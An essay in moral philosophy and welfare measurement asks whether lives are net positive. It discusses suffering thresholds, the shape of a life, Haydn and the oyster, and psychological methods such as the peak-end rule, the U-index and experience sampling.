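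Vagueness explains why every step looks right even if one of them is wrong, but it doesn't show that one is wrong. In the heap paradox, we are certain about both ends of the series. Here we have to compare a year of agony with 34 million years of a hangnail, and nobody can imagine the second. Perhaps that much mild pain is worse. Vinding replies, correctly, that many people would find this harder to believe than a threshold, but their disbelief is unreliable if they can't grasp how long 34 million years is.

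### Mogensen's argument about populations

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, reaches a threshold between lives from premises that many people accept. The basic idea is simple. Enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones, and a tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. So a single tortured life outweighs any number of good ones. Here a slightly bad life is one whose lifetime welfare is just below zero. The full argument has five premises:

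1. Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if one population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.
3. Separability: adding the same people to two populations never changes which is better.
4. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.
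5. Whatever good lives we add to a population, adding enough slightly bad lives along with them makes the outcome worse overall.

The fourth premise is that the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion is false. According to that conclusion, a vast population of people whose lives are almost worth living could be worse than ten billion people in unrelieved agony. Most people find the conclusion hard to accept.

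Mogensen first reduces the number of tortured lives to one. Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad lives. Then, by separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be no worse than two million slightly bad ones. By the same reasoning, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than 10¹⁶ slightly bad ones. This contradicts premise 4 if ten billion is the number in that premise. The same contradiction follows whatever number replaces a million, so one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

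By premise 5, if we add a trillion superb lives to any population, also adding enough slightly bad lives would make the whole addition a change for the worse. One tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives together, so replacing them with it would make the result worse still. Adding nobody would therefore be better than adding a trillion superb lives and one tortured life, and the same is true for any number of superb lives.

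### What it costs to reject a premise

Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion, but asks what we must accept if we reject it. He can't take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. If we give up separability, whether we should add people to the world could depend on others we can't affect, such as the ancient Egyptians. Parfit thought their welfare can't be relevant to whether we have children.

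Completeness is easier to give up, because two populations may not be equally good even though neither is better. But a weaker threshold remains. If ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad lives, no number of good lives can outweigh those ten billion. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people, of whom ten billion would be one in 10¹⁸. Without completeness, we can no longer show that adding even one tortured life along with a trillion superb lives makes the world worse, but we can still show that the result is not at least as good as before, and the two outcomes may be impossible to rank.

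Someone who rejects premise 4 can accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, as many who add up welfare already do. Mogensen considers whether we could reject both by saying that the tortured population and the slightly bad one can't be ranked. Even then, the remaining premises imply that if the future contained enough tortured lives, it would not be worse for all sentient life to end at once.

If premise 5 is false, some lives are so good that adding them makes up for any number of slightly bad ones. This is possible if welfare has two components, one for deeply important things, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for trivial things. Suppose an excellent life is (1, 0), a slightly bad life is (0, −1) and a tortured life is (−1, 0), and we compare totals by the first number, using the second only to break ties. One excellent life and a million slightly bad ones come to (1, −1,000,000), which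 is better than (0, 0). Two excellent lives and a tortured one come to (1, 0), which is also better than (0, 0), so good lives can outweigh torture.

It seems extreme that one excellent life could make up for unlimited trivial harm. In *Totalism Without Repugnance*, Nebel therefore proposes that a difference in important things must exceed a certain size before it outweighs every trivial difference. Mogensen thinks premise 5 also matters for judging the world as it is. Vast numbers of animals die soon after birth, and their lives may be only slightly bad. If the premise is true, there could easily be enough of these lives to outweigh all the good ones.

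Premise 5 seems the most doubtful of the five. The idea that enough bad lives must outweigh any good ones is less plausible when the bad lives are almost worth living. Someone who thinks that no amount of mild pain is as bad as torture already believes that trivial bads don't always add up to something serious, so it would be odd for them to insist that enough trivial bads always outweigh the greatest goods.

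### Omelas and extinction

Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" describes a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a filthy room. Most citizens come to accept this, but some leave and never return. Many readers sympathise with those who leave, which might suggest that these readers believe one person's suffering can be too severe for any amount of happiness in other people's lives to outweigh.

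Mogensen doubts it. He thinks we are reacting to the wrong of using a child for other people's benefit. The people who leave refuse to be complicit, but they don't help the child. To test this, he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and does nothing to sustain the city's happiness, but that rescuing the child would destroy it. In this case, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving the child there.

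In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Vinding replies that the child's misery, though horrific, is far from the worst possible, so a threshold could lie well above it. He also objects that destroying a city involves other bad things. A fairer test of what good can outweigh is whether, if nobody existed yet, we should create the happy citizens and the miserable child together. Mogensen's judgement about the distant child doesn't settle that question.

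T. M. Scanlon's transmitter room case has the same ambiguity as the original story. A technician is in agony during a World Cup broadcast, and we can help him only by interrupting the match for millions of viewers. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Compensation Question* asks whether the number of viewers matters. Someone who says no may think that the agony outweighs all the viewers' enjoyment, or that we owe the technician help regardless of which is greater.

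Mogensen thinks the greatest drawback of his conclusion is that it seems to favour the extinction of all sentient life. The future will almost certainly contain at least one tortured life, and on his view no number of good lives would make up for it. Crisp accepts that a threshold would count in favour of extinction, and suggests that if there is one, the best outcome might be for an asteroid to hit the Earth.

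Mogensen notes that the threshold could be so extreme that we can't be sure anyone will ever reach it. The view also concerns which outcomes are better, and we may have other reasons to preserve humanity. Vinding adds that killing people and frustrating their wishes may be comparable in badness to extreme suffering, even if no good can outweigh such suffering. Humanity might also reduce suffering in the long run, or life might evolve again after an extinction and suffer more. He also questions whether extinction would be bad if it came about because people chose not to have children.

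These replies show that someone can believe in a threshold without wanting to destroy the world. But the view still implies that, if nobody existed yet, it would be better to leave the universe empty than to create a trillion superb lives and one tortured one. Most people will find this the hardest part to accept. Vinding is willing to defend it, but many people who would never sacrifice a child for a city will reject it.

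### What carries over to a single life

Mogensen's threshold is a level of lifetime welfare. A tortured life, in his sense, is terrible as a whole, and his argument doesn't establish whether an hour in a burning car could make Ruth's life terrible. Someone could accept his conclusion and still think her life was excellent. The worry about extinction, like the critical level, concerns the value of the world and not how good her life was for her. Omelas is also a poor test for a single life, because the child never gets any of the city's happiness. A better test is to imagine that the child leaves the room at ten and has seventy wonderful years. Many people who would walk away from Omelas might call that life net positive.

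The structure of the argument does carry over if we replace people with periods of one person's life. It would then need these premises, along with completeness and transitivity:

- Some amount of agony is worse for a person than any amount of mild discomfort.
- Enough mild discomfort can outweigh any amount of good in a life.
- The value of one period doesn't depend on what happens in the others.

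It would follow that no amount of good in a life can outweigh even the shortest period of that agony. But the sequence argument challenges the first premise. The second premise implies that a long enough itch could outweigh eighty excellent years. People who reject the hedonists' conclusion about the long-lived oyster will probably reject this too. Separability is also less plausible within a life than between lives, because an earlier pain can change how a later one feels, and may also change its significance.

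So the population argument gives little support to a threshold within a life, though it doesn't rule one out. If a single hour of Joan's illness did cross such a threshold, her life was net negative wherever we set the zero point and however many joys she had. We couldn't tell this from her yearly scores, because one hour would barely change a year's average.

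## From moments to a lifetime total

Joan's totals have all come from adding up her years. On the additive view, this is how momentary welfare determines lifetime welfare. Let *w*(*t*) be someone's momentary welfare at time *t*, measured from zero and with pain already weighted by the exchange rate. If the person lives for *T* years, their lifetime welfare *W* is

*W* = ∫₀ᵀ *w*(*t*) *dt*

If welfare stays constant within each year, this is just the sum of the yearly figures. The formula depends on three assumptions:

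- Each moment has a value of its own, whatever happens at other times.
- The order of the moments makes no difference.
- Duration counts in full, so a second year at the same level adds as much as the first.

In *All’s Well That Ends Well?*, Fletcher uses "atomism" for theories that make the first two assumptions and treat momentary welfare as more basic than lifetime welfare. An atomist can average momentary welfare instead of adding it up, so the third assumption needs a separate defence.

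### Lives that improve and lives that decline

*Well-Being and Time* (Velleman 1991) compares two lives. One starts with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth and ends with success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other goes from a blissful childhood to a miserable old age. Every moment in one life has an equally good counterpart in the other, so the additive view implies the two lives are equally good. Velleman thinks most people would prefer the life that improves.

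One could reply that we aren't imagining lives with equal total welfare, perhaps because we assume that misery is worse in old age than in childhood. Velleman doubts this, because if someone asked us why we prefer one life, we would say that a life that improves is better than one that declines. But people often don't know why they prefer something, and our memories largely neglect how long an experience lasted, so we may be giving the ending too much weight.

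Velleman also argues that if welfare added up, a happy childhood would limit how badly a life could turn out. Yet nobody, he says, reads the first chapters of a biography and thinks that its subject already has fifteen good years to count against whatever comes later. This argument is less persuasive. If a girl dies at fifteen after a happy childhood, her parents may well say that she had fifteen good years, and those years would have been just as good if she had lived and become unhappy.

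Velleman doesn't think timing alone explains the preference. A politician offered ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties might not care which he got. He would care if he learned that the later success would follow a slow ascent and the earlier one would precede a sudden fall. Velleman concludes that events get part of their value from their place in a life story. Suppose ten unhappy years of marriage are followed by happiness, either because you and your spouse solve your problems or because you divorce and immediately marry someone else. You might be equally well off on every day of both lives, but in the second you regard the ten years as wasted.

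If Velleman is right, no formula based only on the amounts and order of momentary welfare can give the value of a life. Some turns in a life's story may be so bad that no amount of momentary welfare could make up for them.

Other philosophers have proposed simpler rules. As Fletcher explains, Joshua Glasgow and Frances Kamm think that improvement is good in itself, whatever the story behind it, while Michael Slote gives more weight to welfare in the prime of life. Fletcher considers two people who die in early adulthood, one after rising from a deprived childhood to early triumphs and the other after the reverse. He thinks the first life is better and that neither Velleman's account nor Slote's can explain why. He proposes instead that welfare at the end of a life counts for more than welfare at any other time.

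### Whether the difference is already in the moments

Dorsey (2015) compares the American football star O. J. Simpson, whose fame ended in a dramatic downfall, with an invented man called Nospmis, whose life improved just as dramatically. Dorsey is tempted to say that Nospmis had the better life. He thinks the additive view can accommodate this if it drops the assumption that each moment has a value of its own and lets a moment's value depend on its relations to other events. For example, winning the Heisman Trophy, an award for college football players, is better for someone who trained for years than for someone who won it by chance. Nospmis's life then contains more momentary welfare than Simpson's, so adding up the moments ranks it as better.

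The philosopher James Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, objects that on Dorsey's view, later events would also affect earlier welfare. Suppose the athlete who trained for years behaves so insufferably at a party a year after his win that he loses all his friends. He may then have been much worse off on the night of the award than he seemed, which is hard to believe. Velleman likewise thinks that success in adulthood can compensate for an unhappy youth but can't make the youth any happier.

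James Brown also presents a dilemma for the additive view. If Velleman's two lives have equal welfare only before we count the relations between events, counting those relations makes the lives unequal, which changes the example. If the lives are equal even after we count the relations, the additive view implies that neither is better, but people judged that one was. Dorsey could accept the first option and say that our intuition was about lives that are equal in other respects. James Brown grants that one can redescribe the example this way, so the effects on earlier welfare seem the more serious problem.

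Whether we count the value of a life's story within its moments or add it at the end may not affect the verdict on the whole life, but it does matter for the evidence. If Dorsey is right, even a perfect record of how someone was doing at each moment could turn out to be wrong, because later events could change how well the person was doing at earlier moments.

Richard Kraut rejects both approaches in a chapter also titled *Well-Being and Time*. He thinks a life story matters only when it affects our experience, and that we should judge a whole life by adding the good and subtracting the bad. Someone who regards ten years of marriage as wasted will often feel regret, and Kraut counts that regret. But if two people have the same experiences throughout, he thinks a difference in their life stories doesn't make one life better than the other.

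### Haydn and the oyster

In a 1997 guide to Mill, Crisp presented the best-known objection to counting duration in full, which BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reproduces. A soul in heaven is offered a choice between two lives. As the composer Joseph Haydn, it would be successful, cheerful and popular, and die at 77. As an oyster, it would feel only mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath, but could live for as long as it liked. Suppose Haydn's life is worth 100 units a year and the oyster's is worth a hundredth of a unit a year. Haydn's total is 7,700, so on the additive view the oyster's life is better if it lasts more than 770,000 years.

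J. M. E. McTaggart had earlier accepted a similar conclusion, even when the human life lasted a million years. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, describes four ways to resist it. One is to deny that the oyster's pleasures add up over time, because the oyster has no idea of itself as something that lasts. But a newborn baby presumably has no such idea either, and two days of pain are surely worse for a baby than one.

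Another is to say that after a certain time the oyster's pleasure stops being good for it. A milder version is that each further year adds less, so the total approaches a limit. If each year added 1% less than the one before, the oyster's life could never be worth more than 1 unit. This keeps Haydn's life better than the oyster's, but it has strange results for lives that also contain pain. Suppose someone lives for centuries, with 3 units of pleasure and 1 unit of pain every year. If only the pleasure loses value, the total becomes negative after about 283 years, though every year feels the same. If the pain loses value too, ten thousand years of torture are hardly worse than one thousand.

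Kraut prefers to say that some goods belong to a higher order, meaning that enough of them is better than any amount of a lower good. Similarly, a student who writes many C papers is worse than one who writes fewer A papers. Kraut thinks this needs no further explanation, because we know from experience what both mild pleasures and the best human goods are like. On the usual reading, Mill made a similar claim about higher and lower pleasures, but Saunders argues in *J. S. Mill’s Conception of Utility* that Mill allowed trade-offs between quality and quantity, as when we choose between a better wine and more wine. If the rate of exchange is fixed, though, a long enough oyster life is still better than Haydn's. Kraut's view is open to the sequence argument, because a series of slightly better lives could lead from the oyster's to Haydn's.

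Both lives are net positive, whether or not the oyster's is better. But the reasoning that favors the oyster's life also applies to lives that mix misery with mild pleasure. If someone spent ten years at −20 and then lived like the oyster, their life would become net positive after another 20,000 years. Joan's case is much less extreme, but with zero at a score of 5, her mild contentment provides 66 of her 76 positive units. Someone who thinks mild pleasures can't add up to anything important will doubt that her life was net positive.

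### Clock time and felt time

An unpleasant hour can seem much longer than a pleasant one. Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, asks whether welfare depends on how long an experience lasts or on how long it feels. He sets aside beliefs about time, because someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes it was five is no better off for the mistake.

Whether welfare is measured in clock time or felt time could affect net judgements, because time tends to drag when people are in pain and pass quickly when they feel good. Suppose a day contains ten hours of pleasure at +1 and eight hours of pain at −1. In clock time, the total is +2. If an hour of pleasure feels like 50 minutes and an hour of pain feels like 75, the total in felt time is about −1.7. Mogensen points out that this difference could explain why some philosophers think pain counts for more than equally intense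 pleasure of the same length. Anyone who measures welfare in felt time should therefore not also give pain extra weight for this reason.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has studied how animals experience time, holds that a faster rate of experience produces more moments of pain in the same period. It estimates a 70% chance that species differ in morally relevant ways in their experience of time.

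Mogensen argues that felt time doesn't matter in itself. His argument depends on what makes time seem slow. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took only a few seconds. According to one theory, this happens because our thoughts speed up in an emergency, so outside events seem slow by comparison. But a burn isn't worse for you just because you have more thoughts while it lasts. Faster thinking might make the burn more intense, but the formula already counts intensity.

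Mogensen reaches the same conclusion about a theory based on perception, though he admits he can't rule out a better theory on which felt time matters. Until someone finds one, clock time seems the better measure.

### Averaging

If we divide the total by the length of the life, Haydn's life is worth 100 and the oyster's 0.01, however long the oyster lives. But then duration by itself adds no value, so, as Pummer (2017) points out in *Lopsided Lives*, a one-second life with pleasure at an intensity of 1,000 would be better than a 10,000-year life at 999.99999.

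Averaging also means that an added good year can make a life worse. If someone has lived for ten years at +8, an eleventh year at +5 lowers their average from 8 to about 7.7, so it would have been better for them to die before that year began. Conversely, after ten years at −8, another ten at −6 raise the average to −7, so ten more years of misery improve the life. Brown describes both kinds of case and thinks that averaging shouldn't appeal even to people sympathetic to hedonism.

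Dividing a life's total welfare by its length never changes the sign, so a life that is net positive in total is also net positive on average. Averaging can, however, affect whether the life is judged worth continuing.

### Pleasure and other goods

If things other than pleasure are good for us, *w*(*t*) has to combine them with pleasure and pain. The simplest way is to give each item a value and add them up. For example, a mathematician might live for fifty years in severe pain, worth −10 a year, and never feel any pleasure, while her discoveries, knowledge and friendships are worth +11 a year. By this method, her total is +50, so her life is net positive. Even if her pain were far worse, enough further achievement could still outweigh it.

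Pummer argues that pluralists, who believe in several kinds of good, can't easily avoid such results. On one strict principle, a life without pleasure can't have positive welfare, whatever else it contains. The mathematician's life then couldn't be net positive, but many pluralists reject this principle. Pummer relies on the weaker principle that if a life contains no pleasure and at least a certain amount of pain, other goods can't raise its welfare above some finite limit. That limit could be above zero, so the mathematician's life could still be net positive, but her welfare couldn't grow without bound as we add more discoveries.

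A pluralist could accept the limit for lives with at least that much pain and deny it for lives with less. But then two lives could differ only by a single drop of pain that brings one of them up to that amount. If we keep adding knowledge to both, the life with less pain gets better without end, while the other stays below the limit. It is hard to believe that one drop of pain could make such a difference. Pummer finds the same problem if the pluralist also requires a certain amount of pleasure, or requires that some pleasure accompany each achievement.

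One could say instead, as defenders of lexical thresholds do, that the critical amount of pain is vague. Pummer answers that two leading theories of vagueness still imply a sharp boundary somewhere, even if nobody can say where. He leaves open whether another theory would avoid this.

A very long life could contain both great pain and much knowledge and friendship, with all the pain in one half and these goods in the other. If the pain never stops, it is more plausible, at least for humans, that it would prevent someone from acquiring much knowledge or friendship. But Pummer thinks there could be beings who feel pain where we would feel pleasure and who can still pay attention, learn and make friends.

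A pluralist could also cap how much the other goods contribute to welfare. In Pummer's illustration, increasing these goods from 5 to 200 units raises their contribution from 300 to 999, but increasing them from 500 to 20 million units raises it by less than 0.01. He finds it implausible that such a huge increase should hardly matter.

The cap seems the easiest of these results to accept, since few of us have firm views about 20 million units of knowledge. Hedonists who want to limit how good endless mild pleasure can make a life also need either a sharp boundary or a cap. Pummer replies that it is more obvious that the duration of pleasure matters than that mild pleasure has limited value. Pluralists could say something similar about friendship and deny Pummer's limit, though he thinks the limit is hard to deny for a life that is painful at every moment.

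For actual lives, the amount of pain the other goods can offset matters more. If the mathematician's other goods were worth 9 a year instead of 11, her total would be −50. Pummer's argument doesn't establish how much pain such goods offset.

### One life under several rules

Suppose Ines lives for forty years. Her welfare is −4 a year in her first decade, −2 in her second, +1 in her third and +4 in her last. The table compares her life with its mirror image, using rules with arbitrary weights. One rule counts the last decade twice, in the spirit of Fletcher's proposal. Another follows Glasgow and Kamm by adding 2 units for each point her yearly welfare rises and subtracting 2 for each point it falls.

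| Yearly welfare in each decade | Sum | Average per year | Last decade counted twice | Sum adjusted for rises and falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −2, +1, +4 (Ines) | −10 | −0.25 | +30 | +6 |
| +4, +1, −2, −4 (mirror image) | −10 | −0.25 | −50 | −26 |

Ines's life is net negative if we add or average her years, but net positive under both rules that depend on its shape. On Velleman's view, we would also need to know whether her early struggles led to her later success or whether it came from winning the lottery at thirty.

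Ines's sum is close to zero, so a modest adjustment can change its sign. Joan's is further from zero. If a score of 5 is the zero point, her total would still be +30 if her illness had filled her last eight years and her final decade counted twice. If the zero point is 6, her total would be −16 even if all her great joys had come at the very end.

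## What moment-by-moment reports show

The additive view needs a figure for how someone is doing at each moment, and Joan's figures so far have been invented. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed getting real figures by asking people how they feel at the time. *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being* (Kahneman and Krueger, 2006) traces the idea to Bentham and Edgeworth. Kahneman called the continuous flow of pleasure and pain "experienced utility". "Remembered utility" is how a person rates a period afterwards, and it often doesn't match the sum of the moment-by-moment figures.

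### Asking at the time and asking the next day

Experience sampling means asking people at random times of day how they feel at that moment. In many studies, participants carried a handheld computer that prompted them several times a day to record where they were, what they were doing and with whom, and how angry, happy or tired they felt. Phones have made this much easier. *Back to Edgeworth?* (Krekel and MacKerron, 2023) uses more than 2.2 million reports that an app collected from 30,936 people in the United Kingdom over eight years.

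Because the prompts come at random times, the average answer estimates the average over all waking time. If Joan's answers over a year averaged +1, and she was awake for 5,840 hours, her total for the year would be about +5,840. But random prompts are likely to miss rare extremes. Even if a phone had prompted Ruth three times a day for all her 90 years, the chance of a prompt during her hour in the burning car would have been less than one in five, and she almost certainly wouldn't have answered it.

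In the day reconstruction method, people report on the previous day instead. They divide it into episodes, such as commuting or dinner, and note when each began and ended. They then rate how strongly they felt various emotions during each one, from 0 for "not at all" to 6 for "very much". The original questionnaire takes 45 to 75 minutes, and *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience* reports that because of this, researchers have used it mainly with small samples in richer countries. The 2010 American Time Use Survey, which *Child Care Time, Parents’ Well-Being, and Gender* analyses, saved time by asking about feelings in only three randomly chosen activities from each person's day.

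The two methods agree well on broad patterns. Kahneman and Krueger found that both showed tiredness falling to its lowest point around noon, though the data came from different groups of people. In *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method and the Experience Sampling Method*, Lucas and colleagues used both methods to cover the same moments in two studies and found that agreement varied considerably depending on what they compared. A match in broad patterns therefore doesn't guarantee agreement about particular moments.

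Day reconstruction also relies on memory, though only over a day. The economist George Loewenstein, who cycles to work, admits in *That Which Makes Life Worthwhile* (2009) that he would rate his whole commute as negative if he argued with a driver in its last few minutes.

### Cold water and colonoscopies

Researchers ask people to report their feelings throughout the day because people may not remember them accurately. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested this kind of memory in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* with 32 male students. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in water at 14 degrees Celsius for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he kept the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree. The long trial therefore contained all the discomfort of the short one, plus half a minute of milder pain.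 When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 students chose the long one.

The students had recorded their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. It was about 8.4 after a minute and fell by an average of 2.65 as the water warmed. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no improvement and split almost evenly between the two trials. In a repeat of the experiment without the constant rating, 24 of 37 people also chose the long trial, so the result wasn't due to the rating.

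The usual explanation is the peak-end rule, under which people rate a past episode close to the average of its most intense moment and its last moment. In an earlier study, participants read discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The second series contains more discomfort, with a total of 19 instead of 15, but the average of its peak and end is 6, compared with 8 for the first.

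The rule implies duration neglect, meaning that the length of an episode makes little or no difference to how people rate it afterwards. Another experiment used short films, from penguins at play to an amputation, each in two versions, one three times as long as the other. Length had no separate effect on how pleasant or unpleasant people found a film overall. In the cold-water study, the students on average judged correctly which trial was longer, but they didn't use this knowledge when they chose.

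Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found the same pattern in patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The patients reported their pain every minute during procedures that lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. Their later judgements of the total pain reflected the pain at its worst moment and in the last three minutes, and they did not remember long procedures as especially bad.

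Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the colonoscope resting in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end, which is uncomfortable but not very painful. These patients rated their final pain at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the other group, and later rated the whole procedure 4.4, compared with 4.9. About 53% of them came back for another colonoscopy in the following years, compared with 48% of the others. That difference could easily be chance, though it became statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history and findings.

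The trial supports duration neglect more strongly than the peak-end rule. The procedure's length was almost unrelated to how patients remembered it, with a correlation of 0.10. But their average pain predicted their memories better (0.56) than either the peak (0.44) or the final pain (0.33). The longer procedure took only about a minute more on average and was slightly less painful per minute, so the total pain was roughly the same in both groups, and the trial doesn't show that people prefer more pain.

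In *More pain or less?* (1996), Broome asks whether doctors should cause a patient more pain if doing so would make the patient judge the whole episode less bad. On the additive view, the extra pain is bad for the patient, but it could still be worth causing if the less unpleasant memory spares them dread or brings them back for a test that saves their life.

### Wonderful lives that end early

People judge whole lives in much the same way. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) describes three studies in which participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The researchers called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. Participants also rated a terrible life as more desirable when it had some extra years that were only moderately bad. Both results contradict the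 additive view, and the effects were weaker when the extra years came in the middle of the life.

Many philosophers think that the shape of a life matters, which could mean that these participants were right and the additive view is wrong. One way to check is to consider what someone would choose at the point where the shorter episode ends. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone who had finished the first 60 seconds of the cold-water study would turn down a dry towel and keep a hand in the slowly warming water. Similarly, someone at the end of a run of wonderful years would surely accept several mildly pleasant ones rather than die to keep their average high. If so, the extra years are good for the person, and rating the longer life lower looks like a mistake. This doesn't refute Velleman, whose argument concerned how the events of a life are connected, not whether a life should stop at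 its best.

Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, found an even clearer mistake. They asked 68 students to rate short life stories from 0 to 100. In one story, Alex discovers a drug that cures a painful disease and enjoys the world's praise until he dies at 75. In another version, people learn after his death that the drug causes serious birth defects. This lowered the average rating of how good his life was from 86 to 58. A desire theorist could defend that, because Alex wanted to help people and failed. But the students also lowered their rating of the total happiness in his life, from 85 to 72, though nothing that happened after his death could change how he had felt. Evidently, people asked how happy a life was judge more than how the person felt.

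Wirtz, Chiu and Diener found that European and Asian Americans rated their experiences similarly during a week, but European Americans later remembered the week as better than Asian Americans did.

If Joan looked back from her deathbed, she would probably think of the worst of her illness, the summer in Norway and how she had been feeling lately. Her verdict might be much the same whether the illness had lasted eight years or four. Her 66 contented years might hardly count, although they supply most of her positive total if zero is set at a score of 5. Kahneman and Krueger say people generally remember correctly which episodes were pleasant and which were awful, so her memory would be good evidence of that but poor evidence of the total.

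### The U-index

Adding up reports made at the time avoids these problems, but it assumes that everyone uses the rating scale in the same way and that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in feeling. Either assumption may be false. Kahneman and Krueger proposed a measure that needs neither. They call an episode unpleasant if its strongest negative feeling is rated higher than its strongest positive one. Their U-index (for "unpleasant" or "undesirable") is the share of waking time that someone spends in unpleasant episodes. Suppose Joan reconstructed one working day as follows.

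| Episode | Hours | Strongest positive feeling | Strongest negative feeling | Unpleasant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 1 | Happy, 4 | Worried, 1 | No |
| Bus to work | 1 | Happy, 2 | Hassled, 3 | Yes |
| Keeping the accounts | 8 | Enjoying herself, 3 | Worried, 2 | No |
| Bus home | 1 | Friendly, 2 | Frustrated, 4 | Yes |
| Evening with her daughter | 4 | Warm, 5 | Worried, 1 | No |
| Quarrel with a neighbour | 1 | Happy, 1 | Angry, 6 | Yes |

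Three of Joan's 16 waking hours were unpleasant, so her U-index for the day is 3/16, or about 19%. A more reserved person who felt exactly the same might rate every feeling half as high. Their average ratings would be half of Joan's, but their U-index would also be 19%, because the strongest feeling in each episode would still be the same.

The drawback is that the U-index doesn't measure intensity. If Joan had spent the last hour being tortured instead of quarrelling, her U-index would still be 19%. Loewenstein points out that raising an electric shock from 10 volts to 110 would leave the index unchanged, while making the shock last 10% longer would raise its contribution to the index by 10%.

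For the same reason, a U-index above 50% doesn't mean that a day was net negative. Suppose Joan had been slightly more worried at work, rating her worry 4 instead of 2. Eleven of her 16 hours would then be unpleasant, and her U-index would rise to 69%. But if we subtract the strongest negative rating from the strongest positive one in each episode, multiply by the episode's hours and add up the results, her total falls from +19 to +3, which is still positive.

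The economist William Nordhaus objected that a person's different emotions have no common zero or unit, so nobody can say which is strongest. Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues reply in *Rejoinder* (2009) that a runner who can tell whether a sprained ankle hurts more or less than before should also be able to tell whether a run is more painful than enjoyable. That seems right for clear cases, but not for close ones. Loewenstein doesn't think that being moderately happy and slightly more stressed is a negative state overall. He adds that the result depends on wording, since replacing "happy" with "ecstatic" would make more episodes count as unpleasant.

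Kahneman and Krueger calculated the index for one day in the lives of 909 working women in Texas. On average, the women spent 17.7% of their time in an unpleasant state. The figure was 29% for the morning commute, 21% for work and 4% for intimate relations. Women who were very satisfied with their lives spent 11% of their time in an unpleasant state, and those who were not at all satisfied spent 49%.

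If 17.7% of time is unpleasant, there are about 4.6 pleasant hours for every unpleasant one. A typical day in this sample was therefore net positive unless the unpleasant hours were, on average, more than 4.6 times as bad as the pleasant hours were good. But a tenth of the women accounted for 38% of all the unpleasant time, so they spent about two-thirds of their day in an unpleasant state. For their day to be net positive, their pleasant hours would have to be about twice as good as their unpleasant hours were bad. Some of these women probably just had a bad day, and we can't tell from one day how many of them live like this.

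A more common measure, net affect, is the average positive rating minus the average negative one, so it keeps some information about intensity. In the Texas data it was above zero for every activity, even the morning commute, which scored 2.09. But the negative average covers six feelings, most of which were absent most of the time. A woman who was as angry as the scale allowed but felt none of the other five would have a negative average of only 1. An average net affect above zero is therefore weak evidence that an hour was worth having.

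### Hours people would skip

A more direct approach is to ask people whether they want the experience they are having. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill cited an unpublished study by the psychologists Killingsworth, Stewart and Greene. According to the blog post *40% of the average life isn't worth living*, which relays the account, about 8,500 people reported at random times what they were doing, how long it would last, and whether they would skip to the end if doing so had no bad consequences. Everything would turn out as if they had done the activity, but they would not experience it. Someone making tea, for example, would find themselves already drinking it. On average, people chose to skip about 40% of their waking time.

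The post infers that these hours were worse than nothing, and calculates that an average American would skip 23 years of adult life. The question resembles Skyrms and Narens's test for zero, on which a feeling is neutral if an hour of it is worth as much as no time at all. But it works as that test only if people realise that skipping gives them no extra time later. In ordinary life, finishing a chore early leaves more time for something better. Anyone who answers with that in mind will skip whatever is less enjoyable than what comes next, even if it is mildly pleasant. For example, they might skip a pleasant bus ride to get to dinner sooner.

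The comparison with the U-index supports this worry. People wanted to skip 40% of their time, but the women in Texas spent only 18% of theirs in an unpleasant state. The samples and methods differ, so the gap may mean little. If it is real, people would skip many hours in which their strongest feeling was positive. Either they were impatient, or a mildly pleasant hour isn't worth having for its own sake. The second explanation would put Joan's years of mild contentment at or below zero.

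Even if every skipped hour was bad, it wouldn't follow that life is net negative for most people, or for 40% of them. Someone who skips 40% of their time keeps 60%, so their life is net positive unless the skipped hours are, on average, more than one and a half times as bad as the others are good. Yes-or-no answers don't show how good or bad each hour was, so the researchers also compared experiences in various ways, and concluded that about 12% of people would skip their lives on balance. This figure is more relevant to net judgements than the 40%, but it depends on how they made the comparisons, which readers of MacAskill's book could not check because the study was unpublished. If people skipped some hours out of impatience, that would also affect the 12% figure.

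People may also want to keep experiences that feel bad. For example, few would skip a parent's funeral, however painful.

### What feelings leave out

Loewenstein thinks most of what makes life worthwhile doesn't show up in momentary feelings. During the Second World War, his father was interned in a French prison camp, where he was so hungry that he dug up worms and chewed shoe leather. His father later called it the peak experience of his life, because he had survived by his wits among comrades who depended on one another. Loewenstein and his wife once spent a Thanksgiving holiday caring for her ailing father. Much of it was distressing, and their U-index would have been high. But they were expressing their love for him, and Loewenstein doesn't regard the time as a loss.

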